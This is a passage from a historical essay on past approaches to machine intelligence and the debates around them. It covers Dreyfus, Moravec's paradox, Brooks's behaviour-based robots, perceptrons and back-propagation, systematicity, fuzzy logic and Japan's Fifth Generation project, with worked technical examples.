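Brey reports that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised the paper. Papert called it irresponsible and its facts "almost always wrong". Some of his corrections are damaging. Dreyfus had accused Simon of announcing a program that would play brilliant chess endings, but Simon's article described rules for people to follow in the middle of the game. But Papert was defending his own field and colleagues, and exposing mistakes about particular programs did not show that programs had the abilities Dreyfus said they lacked.

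Muehlhauser expected to side with the paper's critics, because he doubted that a philosopher in the continental European tradition would have much of value to say about AI. After reading the paper, he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had mostly ignored it and often misrepresented it when they did reply. He put off explaining his verdict in detail, so the verdict is better evidence that the paper is worth reading than that each of its arguments is sound.

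Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with seeing the cycle of early success, high hopes and disappointment, and with correctly expecting the optimism of 1965 to fade. He also recognised how much trouble ambiguity, context and unconscious perception would cause. They think he took his predictions too far, especially in writing that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". By 2014 computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could produce understandable translations. Dreyfus had not foreseen that AI researchers would develop new methods for the problems he identified.

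### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus had found programs weakest at things children do easily. Moravec made the same observation from the engineering side in *Mind Children* (1988), and it became known as Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that a one-year-old's skills in seeing and moving remained extremely hard for them.

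He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people now do both so well that they don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and badly, which makes it easier for a machine to match them.

Armstrong and colleagues define the paradox more strongly, as the principle that high-level reasoning needs very little computation and sensorimotor skills need an enormous amount. Moravec's own later figures don't entirely support that. He estimated that Deep Blue had about 3,000 times the computing power needed to match the retina. The retina does only the first stage of seeing, but world-class chess still took a lot of computation. The paradox is more reliable as a warning that what is difficult for people is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines.

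### Brooks's layered robots

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus mentions the body only in a footnote, where he says that it might turn out to be essential to intelligence. He defended that view in later work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar position by building robots, and set out his approach in papers from 1986 to 1991.

A typical robot of the time took in an image, built a model of its surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. Moravec's Stanford Cart worked this way, and in 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. If someone moved a chair while the Cart was computing, its plan could be wrong before it set off.

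Brooks replaced this sequence with layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors, all running at once. He called the design the subsumption architecture. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer keeps working if the higher one fails. His robot Allen, which had a ring of sonar sensors, shows how this works:

1. The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats each sonar echo as a push away from the object, stronger when the object is close, and adds the pushes together to get a direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen sat still until someone approached, then moved away.
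2. The next layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes from obstacles. It needs no information about furniture, because the avoidance layer deals with that.
3. The top layer explores. It looks for a distant place and replaces the random direction with a heading towards it.

Suppose Allen is crossing a room when someone steps in front of it. The avoidance layer turns the robot aside but sends the exploring layer no information about the obstacle. The exploring layer measures the robot's actual movement from its wheels, detects that it is off course, and sends a new heading. Allen gets around the person without representing a person, a room or a route. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", since a robot can look again instead of relying on a description that may be out of date.

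The approach worked well for simple robots. Herbert, a later robot, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. Its arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, not when it received a message that a can was in reach. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground. Brooks also co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner brought behaviour-based control into homes from 2002.

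### Why it stopped short, and what became of Cog

Brooks hoped that the same method would lead by stages to human-level intelligence. He pointed out that moving and surviving took far longer to evolve than language or expert knowledge, and inferred that these later abilities would be fairly simple once the rest was in place. The evolutionary record may not support that inference. Many animals move superbly but never learn to talk, so the later abilities may be very hard to engineer even though they evolved quickly.

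The philosopher David Kirsh made the main objection to Brooks's approach in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He argued that layered behaviours suit tasks in which the present surroundings indicate what to do next. Planning a journey for next month, or working out why last week's experiment failed, requires thinking about things that can't be sensed at the time.

Brooks's robots also had an engineering problem. Symbolic AI had got stuck because people had to write all the rules, and these robots similarly needed people to design each layer by hand. Every new layer could interfere with those already there. Three layers make 3 pairs that might conflict, and thirty make 435. Brooks himself asked in 1991 how many layers anyone could add before the interactions became unmanageable, and whether such systems could learn.

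In 1993 Brooks's group began Cog, a robot with a humanlike head, torso and arms. They reasoned that a humanlike mind would need a humanlike body and experience of dealing with people. Cog learned to point at objects it saw, and it could follow movement with its eyes, turn a crank and play with a Slinky. It never came close to the general abilities of a small child. The project ended in 2003, and Cog went to the MIT Museum.

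Cog had little computing power and weak learning methods by later standards, so its failure does not show that bodies are unimportant. Language models are stronger evidence against the idea that a body has to come first, because they gained wide intellectual abilities without one. Whether text is enough for understanding the physical world is still an open question, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that it is not. Brooks remains sceptical of fast timelines, and since 2018 he has published dated predictions and graded them every year.

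## Neural networks against symbolic AI

In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, proposed a way for a machine to acquire skills that nobody could write down, something Dreyfus and Brooks did not offer. His perceptron learned from examples, and its supporters hoped it would do much of what symbolic programs could not. Most of them gave up on it within about ten years, but its much larger successors now dominate AI.

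### Rosenblatt's perceptron

A perceptron receives an image through a grid of light sensors, which Rosenblatt called the retina. Fixed, mostly random connections lead from the sensors to association units, each of which responds to some combination of sensors. Adjustable connections lead from these units to the output units, which give the answer. The first machine, the Mark I, had 400 sensors, 512 association units and 8 output units. Only the last set of connections could learn, so people now call this design a single-layer perceptron.

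The best-known version of the perceptron's learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the rule strengthens its connections from every active association unit, and if it is on when it should be off, the rule weakens them. If any set of weights gives the right answer for every training example, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed this at first, but that it turned out to be correct.

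Rosenblatt's first results were modest. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated how well a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer would tell squares from circles. He predicted that after training on 100 of each, it would be right 92 percent of the time on shapes it had seen and 85 percent on new ones. But he also announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that automatic translation of speech was one stage beyond that. He warned that practical applications were not close, and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

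The newspapers did not report the warning. In July 1958 the US Navy's research office, which was funding the project, demonstrated a simulated perceptron in Washington. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the machine compared images by how much they overlapped on the retina, and a square on the left did not overlap with one on the right. It had therefore not learned to recognise squares. To recognise them anywhere, it had to see examples in many positions.

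Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "happy bloodhounds". He was partly to blame for their coverage, since he wrote in 1959 that the perceptron could have original ideas. But he was open about its technical limits, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. Neural networks now do nearly everything he hoped for in 1958, although no single-layer perceptron ever did.

### Exclusive-or

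Some simple tasks are beyond a single-layer perceptron however long it trains. The standard example is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the output unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly, with weights w₁ and w₂, and gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

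| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights can satisfy all the conditions.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With w₁ and w₂ set to 1 and θ set to 0.5, the output unit receives 1 and turns on when only one input is on. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. Researchers in the early 1960s knew that hidden units could do this, but they had no good general rule for training them.

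### What Minsky and Papert proved

The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) are more general than the exclusive-or proof that people often describe as the book's main result. They concern perceptrons whose association units each receive only part of the input image. Without some such restriction there would be little to prove, because a single association unit that received the whole image could compute the answer by itself.

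Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity (whether the number of active sensors is odd or even) requires at least one association unit that takes input from the entire retina. With two sensors, parity is the same as exclusive-or. They also proved that detecting connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece) requires some unit to take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the retina gets bigger.

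When every association unit sees only a small patch, the output unit cannot detect connectedness, for the same reason it cannot compute exclusive-or. A figure with three long parallel lines shows why. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go to the same line, the other outer line is disconnected, so the figure is in one piece only when the strokes go to different lines. No unit can see both ends, so what each end adds to the total depends only on the stroke there. The output unit would therefore have to compute exclusive-or from the sum of two separate contributions, which the four conditions rule out.

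Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a good reply if the perceptron is a model of human vision, but a weaker one if the aim is human-level AI. People can count the dots one by one, and Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary computer program can easily do the same.

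The book proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert gave only their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile", and said that finding out whether they were right was an important research problem.

### How a limited result became a verdict

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, though its theorems did not establish this. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had money, institutions and authority.

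Part of the conflict was personal. Minsky and Rosenblatt had both attended the Bronx High School of Science, and their quarrels at conferences drew an audience. Minsky had worked on neural networks and got little from them. Charles Rosen, who led a rival network project at the Stanford Research Institute, thought Minsky was upset to see someone else become famous for a field he had abandoned. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, and said they both thought money spent on network research was wasted.

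Symbolic AI had much more money. According to Olazaran's interviews with former Navy officials, their office could offer a project about $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA supported symbolic AI and never gave Rosenblatt a large grant. He promised few applications at a time when the government increasingly wanted them. But one of the Navy officials, Marshall Yovits, doubted that more money would have helped, because the technology to build a useful large perceptron didn't exist.

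Most of the other leading network researchers had also left before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved to antennas and signal filters. Rosen's group lost its funding in 1966, turned to symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey. The book can't have caused these departures, but its main arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s. Rosenblatt continued until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

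Nilsson, who worked in Rosen's group, gives a simpler explanation in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. He thinks networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train several layers. Olazaran's history supports this, since it shows that all the main groups had tried to do so and got stuck. But Olazaran assumes that a position's technical superiority is a result of winning a controversy and never a cause, which rules out Nilsson's explanation in advance. I think Olazaran shows convincingly that the theorems did not justify abandoning neural networks, but not that researchers were foolish to leave, since their methods weren't working and they had other things to do.

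The verdict against neural networks then helped to sustain itself. Newell and Simon claimed in 1976 that symbolic AI had no specific rival, but its main rival had only recently disappeared from the field. Minsky boasted in 1981 that his book with Papert had "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons. By 1988, when networks were popular again, Papert was saying that more than half of the book was favourable to them.

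### Back-propagation

Hidden units are hard to train because any of the earlier connections may be partly responsible for a wrong final answer, and it is difficult to know which units to change. A hard threshold makes this worse, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

Back-propagation solves this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve f. Every small change to a weight now makes a small change to the error, and calculus gives its size. For one training example:

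1. Run the network forwards and compare its output y with the correct answer t.
2. For the output unit, compute δ = (y − t) f′(s), where s is the total input to the unit and f′(s) is the slope of the curve at that point.
3. For each hidden unit, take the δ of every unit it feeds, multiply each by the weight of the connection, add up the results and multiply by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. This gives the hidden unit's δ. Repeat for each earlier layer.
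4. Change each weight by −η × δ × a, where δ belongs to the unit that receives the signal, a is the activity of the unit that sends it, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

A hidden unit with a strong connection to a badly wrong output therefore gets a large correction. Back-propagation finds all the corrections in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward run. Testing each weight separately would take an extra forward run for every weight.

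David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying way of calculating derivatives in 1970, and Paul Werbos had already proposed applying it to neural networks. Neural networks were unpopular, which probably delayed the method's adoption, though it is hard to say by how long.

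Back-propagation did not disprove any of Minsky and Papert's theorems. It also lacks the perceptron's guarantee of success, because training can settle on weights that are better than any close to them but not the best possible. But networks with hidden units could now learn exclusive-or and much else, so Minsky and Papert were wrong to judge the extension to multiple layers sterile.

### ImageNet and the missing hardware

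Even after researchers had a method for training neural networks, the networks took more than twenty years to prevail. In the 1990s, other statistical methods often did as well on the small data sets of the time and were easier to train. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, describes neural network research as dying a second time and returning two decades later as "deep learning".

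The decisive result came in 2012 from the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with eight layers of learned weights. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the correct category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. Within a few years nearly all serious entrants used neural networks. The win also persuaded researchers who had spent their careers designing visual features by hand. Sutton later called this pattern, in which learning overtakes hand-designed methods, the bitter lesson.

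AlexNet improved on the networks of the 1980s in several ways but still learned by back-propagation. The bigger change was in scale. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, whereas the Mark I had at most 4,096 adjustable connections. It learned from 1.2 million photographs taken from the web and labelled by thousands of paid workers. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

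Nobody could have done this in 1969, even with the right algorithm. Running AlexNet forwards on one photograph takes about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations, and a training step takes about three times as many. Training went through the photographs roughly 90 times, for a total of about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, could do at most about 36 million operations a second, so it would have needed some 400 years.

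A smaller success might have been possible much earlier. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used back-propagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. They had 7,291 training examples, and training took three days on a workstation that was probably no faster than the CDC 7600. So the lack of back-propagation may have delayed success on modest tasks like this one by fifteen or twenty years, but had little effect on when networks could recognise ordinary photographs.

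The sceptics of 1969 were therefore right that the perceptrons they knew were very limited and that building bigger ones would not have removed those limits. They were wrong to expect little from adding more layers. Rosenblatt's supporters were right about the general approach but had no way to show it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

Neural networks were always well suited to recognising images, but defenders of symbolic AI had a stronger case on language and reasoning. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made that case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in response to the revival of neural networks that followed back-propagation.

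Fodor and Pylyshyn began by observing that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and vice versa. They called this systematicity, and thought it was true of thought in general as well as language. Symbolic AI can explain it easily. If the mind stores the first sentence as a structure with separate parts for John, the girl and loving, it has everything it needs to build the second.

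A neural network can learn to respond to one sentence without the other, depending on its training and connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks without structured representations can't explain systematicity. They argued that a network with such representations is only a way of building a symbolic system, just as transistors are, so the real theory of the mind is still symbolic.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without having a separate symbol for each part. He later developed this into a method called tensor products. In a small example, the activity pattern for John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number for a person by each number for a role puts the person in that role. John as lover is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and the girl as loved one is (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6).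 Adding them gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6) for "John loves the girl". The same method gives (0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8) for "the girl loves John".

Both sentences use the same four units, and no unit stands for a word, but the network can still recover the parts. To find the lover in the first sentence, the network multiplies the first pair of numbers by (0.6, 0.8) and adds the products, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The same steps with the second pair give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The answer is (1, 0), which stands for John.

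Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these parts can be recovered but aren't actually present, so they can't cause anything. They also said Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, when he needed to show why minds must be. The second objection is better, but it applies to symbolic programs too. A programmer could easily write one that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "The girl loves John." Both sides still have to explain why the mind has the right rules, and for networks the explanation could be learning.

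### Testing systematicity

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether trained networks behave systematically. They trained networks to translate 20,910 simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When they picked the training commands at random, the best networks got more than 99 percent of the remaining commands right.

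Then they held back commands more deliberately. The training data included "jump" only by itself, but included verbs such as "walk" and "run" in all kinds of combinations. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice" immediately. The best network got about 1 percent of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, the networks trained on short action sequences and had to produce longer ones, and the best got about 21 percent right. These results supported Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction, at least for the networks of the time, and encouraged people such as Gary Marcus who want to combine networks with symbolic methods.

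In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni largely reversed the "jump" result. They tested 25 people on a small invented language, in which words such as "dax" stood for coloured circles and others stood for operations such as repeating a colour three times. After people had seen 14 examples, about 81 percent of their answers matched the rules. The researchers then trained a network with no built-in symbols on 100,000 small tasks in which the words' meanings kept changing, so memorising a vocabulary would not help. It scored about 82 percent and made some of the same mistakes as people.

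The network also got more than 99 percent of the new "jump" commands right, but it failed completely when the answers had to be longer than those in its training. It had practised on a vast number of very similar tasks. So the experiment shows that an ordinary network can learn to be systematic if its training rewards this, but not that it will be systematic in general.

Large language models have done better on length. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that broke commands into simpler ones. The model then got at least 99 percent right on the same length test, compared with 16 percent with a more usual prompt. It could therefore handle the longer commands, but people had to supply the method of breaking them down. The commands had been public since 2017, so the model may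 have seen them in training.

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations as they grew larger and received more training data, provided the training covered enough of the possible combinations. When the networks succeeded, simple linear calculations could recover the parts of the task from the activity of the hidden units. This looks much like what Smolensky proposed. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that such a network merely implements a symbolic system. But if training alone can produce one, nobody has to design the symbols, and the objection no longer gives much reason to doubt that neural networks could reach human-level AI.

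## Fuzzy logic and the Fifth Generation project

In the 1980s, as neural networks were returning to favour, Japan backed two other approaches to machine intelligence, fuzzy logic and the Fifth Generation project. Fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, was used in trains, cameras and washing machines. The Fifth Generation project was a government programme to build parallel computers that used ordinary true-or-false logic. The computers worked, but hardly anyone outside the project used them.

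### Fuzzy sets

Most categories people use have no sharp boundary. The electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed a mathematics for such categories in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). An ordinary set of tall men either includes a man or excludes him, but a fuzzy set gives him a grade of membership between 0 and 1. A man of 1.75 metres might have a grade of 0.5.

Fuzzy logic treats these grades as degrees of truth. If t(A) is the degree to which A is true, the standard rules are:

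- t(A and B) is the smaller of t(A) and t(B).
- t(A or B) is the larger of t(A) and t(B).
- t(not A) is 1 − t(A).

In fuzzy logic, a man who is tall to degree 0.5 and strong to degree 0.8 is "tall and strong" to degree 0.5, "tall or strong" to degree 0.8 and "not strong" to degree 0.2. When every degree is 0 or 1, fuzzy logic gives the same answers as classical logic. The degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Many of its critics object to this property, which also makes fuzzy logic very easy to compute.

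### A controller with three rules

Fuzzy logic had its greatest success in automatic control. Ebrahim Mamdani, an engineer in London, used it in the 1970s to run a small steam engine from rules in everyday language. A controller for a fan can work in much the same way. Suppose the room is at 26°C with 70 percent humidity:

1. The controller turns the readings into grades. "Hot" rises steadily from 0 at 20°C to 1 at 30°C, so the room is hot to degree 0.6 and not hot to degree 0.4. "Humid" rises from 0 at 40 percent to 1 at 80 percent, so the room is humid to degree 0.75 and not humid to degree 0.25.
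2. It works out how strongly each rule applies. "If hot and humid, run at 100 percent" applies to degree 0.6, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.75. "If hot and not humid, run at 60 percent" applies to degree 0.25. "If not hot, run at 20 percent" applies to degree 0.4.
3. It takes an average of the three speeds, weighted by those degrees: (0.6 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.4 × 20) / (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.4) = 66.4 percent.

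At 27°C the same calculation gives 72.8 percent. So the fan speeds up gradually, whereas a rule with a fixed cut-off would make its speed jump. If the fan is too noisy on dry days, an engineer can lower the 60 without changing the other rules.

The controller has exact readings of temperature and humidity, so the grades don't measure uncertainty. The controller uses them only to blend its rules. The weighted average in the last step comes from a method that Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno published in 1985, not from Zadeh's three rules.

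### Trains, cameras and washing machines

The best-known fuzzy controller drove the trains on the subway in Sendai, which opened in July 1987. Seiji Yasunobu and Shoji Miyamoto of Hitachi based it on the judgements of experienced drivers. The controller was only partly fuzzy. For each possible setting of the motor or brake, it used an ordinary numerical model to predict what the train would do. It then used fuzzy sets to grade the predicted result on criteria such as comfort, energy use and stopping accuracy, and chose the best setting.

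Consumer products followed. Matsushita sold a washing machine that adjusted its cycle to the laundry and a camcorder that corrected for shaky hands. In 1990 "fuzzy" won a Japanese award for new words, but the name was less welcome elsewhere. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994), a printed debate between supporters and critics, mentions that Honda put a fuzzy controller in the automatic transmission of its 1994 Accord but called it "grade logic" in its brochures.

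### Zadeh's larger claims

Zadeh wanted fuzzy logic to do much more than improve washing machines. He credited fuzzy products with a high "machine IQ", and in the 1990s he promoted "soft computing", his name for a combination of fuzzy logic, neural networks and probabilistic methods. Soft computing was meant to take advantage of the imprecision that most tasks tolerate. A driver can park a car without knowing its position to the millimetre, and a parking program can be simpler and cheaper if it doesn't calculate the position that precisely.

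In 1980 Zadeh expected fuzzy sets to become a standard tool for systems too complex or ill-defined for conventional techniques. That was a fairly good forecast for control engineering. *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence* (Zadeh, 2008) argued that AI's existing tools could not reach human level because they depended largely on two-valued logic. People reason and converse with imprecise information, and they do many tasks without measuring anything. Zadeh wrote that "a paradigm shift is needed" to give machines these abilities, and he proposed "computing with words".

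In computing with words, a program reasons from statements in ordinary language. In the 1994 debate, Zadeh asked how probable it is that Z is large when X is medium, given two rules: if X is small, it is very likely that Z is large, and if X is large, it is not likely that Z is large. A fuzzy program would represent "small", "medium" and "very likely" as fuzzy sets and calculate a fuzzy probability from them. But Zadeh admitted that the calculation could take a lot of computing power and that nobody yet had a less demanding approximate method for rules like these. Someone would also have to specify what "small" means for ants, elephants and loans.

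In 2008, Zadeh thought a machine was unlikely to pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future. Language models now roughly meet Turing's standard. They learned how to use vague words from vast amounts of text, without anyone having to define those words as fuzzy sets. Zadeh may well have been right that rules in two-valued logic could not handle everyday language, but machines did not need fuzzy logic to hold a conversation.

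### Kalman, Haack and the probability theorists

Rudolf Kalman, whose method for estimating positions from noisy measurements helped guide the Apollo spacecraft, attacked Zadeh's ideas at a conference in 1972. He called fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness" that produced appealing slogans without the hard work of science. The complaint was reasonable then, because Zadeh had no working applications to show, but it became much less so once fuzzy controllers were running trains.

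The philosopher Susan Haack objected in 1979 to the idea of degrees of truth. She argued that when people call a statement "partly true", they usually mean that one part is true and another is not. She also thought that fuzzy logic failed to avoid artificial precision. Saying that a man is tall to degree 0.5, rather than 0.47, is as arbitrary as saying that tallness begins at 1.80 metres. This is a serious problem for a theory of what "tall" means, but it hardly matters to an engineer, who can adjust the number until the fan works well.

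Probability theorists thought fuzzy logic's rules gave wrong answers about uncertainty. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, two of the critics in the 1994 debate, imagined that John Doe's plane had crashed and nobody knew whether he was alive. If "John Doe is alive" gets 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5. Fuzzy logic then gives 0.5 to "John Doe is both alive and dead", which should get zero. They cited the physicist Richard Cox, who had argued that any consistent numerical measure of plausibility must obey the laws of probability.

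Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets replied that degrees of truth are not degrees of uncertainty. John Doe is either alive or dead, and a value of 0.5 for "John Doe is alive" measures only what people know about him. But a man of 1.75 metres can be tall to degree 0.5 even when everybody knows his exact height. For uncertain facts they recommended a separate theory, possibility theory, in which the value of a compound statement doesn't always follow from the values of its parts.

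The distinction answers the John Doe example, but the philosopher Kit Fine had shown in 1975 that the rules can go wrong with vague words too. Suppose Tom is tall to degree 0.5 and his slightly shorter brother Sam to degree 0.4. The rules then give "Sam is tall and Tom is not" a degree of 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.5. But it should get zero, because Sam cannot be tall if his taller brother isn't. The rules fail here because they use only the two degrees, not the relation between the statements.

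### Elkan's theorem

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, made the most famous attack in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993). He claimed that fuzzy logic's standard rules allow only two truth values if formulas that are equivalent in classical logic must always have the same degree of truth.

He used two ways of writing "if A, then B". One is "not (A and not B)", and the other is "B or (not A and not B)". In classical logic they are true in exactly the same cases. Now let A be true to degree 0.3 and B to degree 0.4:

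- "A and not B" gets the smaller of 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.3. So "not (A and not B)" gets 0.7.
- "Not A and not B" gets the smaller of 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.6. So "B or (not A and not B)" gets the larger of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.6.

The two formulas disagree in the same way whenever t(A) < t(B) < 0.5, since the first then has the value 1 − t(A) and the second has the value 1 − t(B). The same argument, with A and B swapped or either one replaced by its negation, rules out every combination except those in which t(B) equals t(A) or 1 − t(A). If A has degree 0.3, every other statement must therefore have degree 0.3 or 0.7. If one statement is completely true, every statement must have degree 0 or 1.

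The mathematics is correct, but defenders of fuzzy logic had never accepted the requirement. Dubois and Prade made this reply in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, as did Zadeh in the 1994 debate. The two formulas are equivalent only if "B or not B" is always completely true, a principle called the law of excluded middle. Fuzzy logic rejects that law on purpose, because a man can be borderline tall. If B is true to degree 0.4, "B or not B" is true only to degree 0.6, which is why the second formula has a lower value.

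So Elkan did not show that fuzzy logic is inconsistent. His better point was that a programmer who rewrites a rule in a form that looks equivalent may change the program's answers without noticing. He thought this could easily happen when programmers simplify a large set of rules, and cited a remark by Hamid Berenji of NASA that they often merge "if A, then if B, then C" into "if A and B, then C". That change is harmless under the standard rules of fuzzy logic when "if A, then B" means "not A or B", but other changes, such as the one in the theorem, can alter the answers.

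### Why the controllers worked anyway

Elkan argued that fuzzy controllers succeeded because of their simplicity rather than their fuzzy logic. Most had fewer than 100 rules, and many had fewer than 20. Each rule connected sensor readings directly to a setting, so no rule used another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning programs could adjust the numbers in the rules gradually and observe the effects, and it was fairly easy to find which rule to fix. Elkan thought almost any set of rules with adjustable numbers would have worked as well.

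Berenji replied that this had the explanation backwards, and that controllers need so few rules because each fuzzy rule covers a wide range of situations. The fan's three rules do cover every temperature and humidity, which gives the reply some support. Elkan answered that blending rules helps only locally, and that the number of rules needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If an engineer divides each input into five grades and writes a rule for every combination, two inputs need 25 rules and six need 15,625.

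Elkan also doubted that fuzzy logic could handle the knowledge in an expert system. His example was a melon that seems red inside with strength 0.5 and green outside with strength 0.8. Under fuzzy logic, it is a watermelon with strength 0.5. Elkan thought the answer should be higher, because the two signs support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that probability theory doesn't allow this either, since two things can't be more likely to be true together than the less likely one is alone. They are right if the 0.5 already takes account of the green skin. If it doesn't, learning about the skin should raise it by an amount that no fixed rule can determine without information about melons.

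Elkan searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic. Zadeh named several counterexamples, including Cadiag-2, a medical diagnosis system, but Elkan found that it was still in clinical trials. The philosopher Phil Serchuk, in *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's distinction between controllers and expert systems, but agrees that supporters still have to explain why fuzzy logic is the right way to model vagueness. The success of the controllers can't settle that question, and it is even weaker evidence that fuzzy logic was a route to human-level AI.

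### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale chips. As well as using different parts, the fifth generation's machines were to have a step of logical inference as their basic operation. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, where the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi led the work.

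ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out how to answer questions from them. The best-known such language, Prolog, dates from the early 1970s. A small Prolog program might contain the facts that Ann is a parent of Dan and of Bob, and that Bob is a parent of Cara. It would also contain the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, Prolog first looks for a child of Ann and finds Dan. It then looks for a child of Dan and finds none, so it goes back, tries Bob and finds Cara.

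This seemed well suited to parallel machines, because one processor could follow Dan while another followed Bob. Computers in 1981 made perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the planners wanted 100 million to a billion. They also wanted machines that could understand speech and pictures. One target was a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, with people correcting the rest.

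The project cost about 54 billion yen, or over $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. ICOT built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds of about 100 million inferences a second, at the bottom of the target range. It also wrote an operating system in its own parallel logic language, KL1, and experimental programs for legal reasoning and protein analysis. One of its theorem provers settled some open questions in algebra. But the main programme had dropped its goals for translation, speech and vision early on. Few people wanted the software when the ministry offered it free to everyone in 1992.

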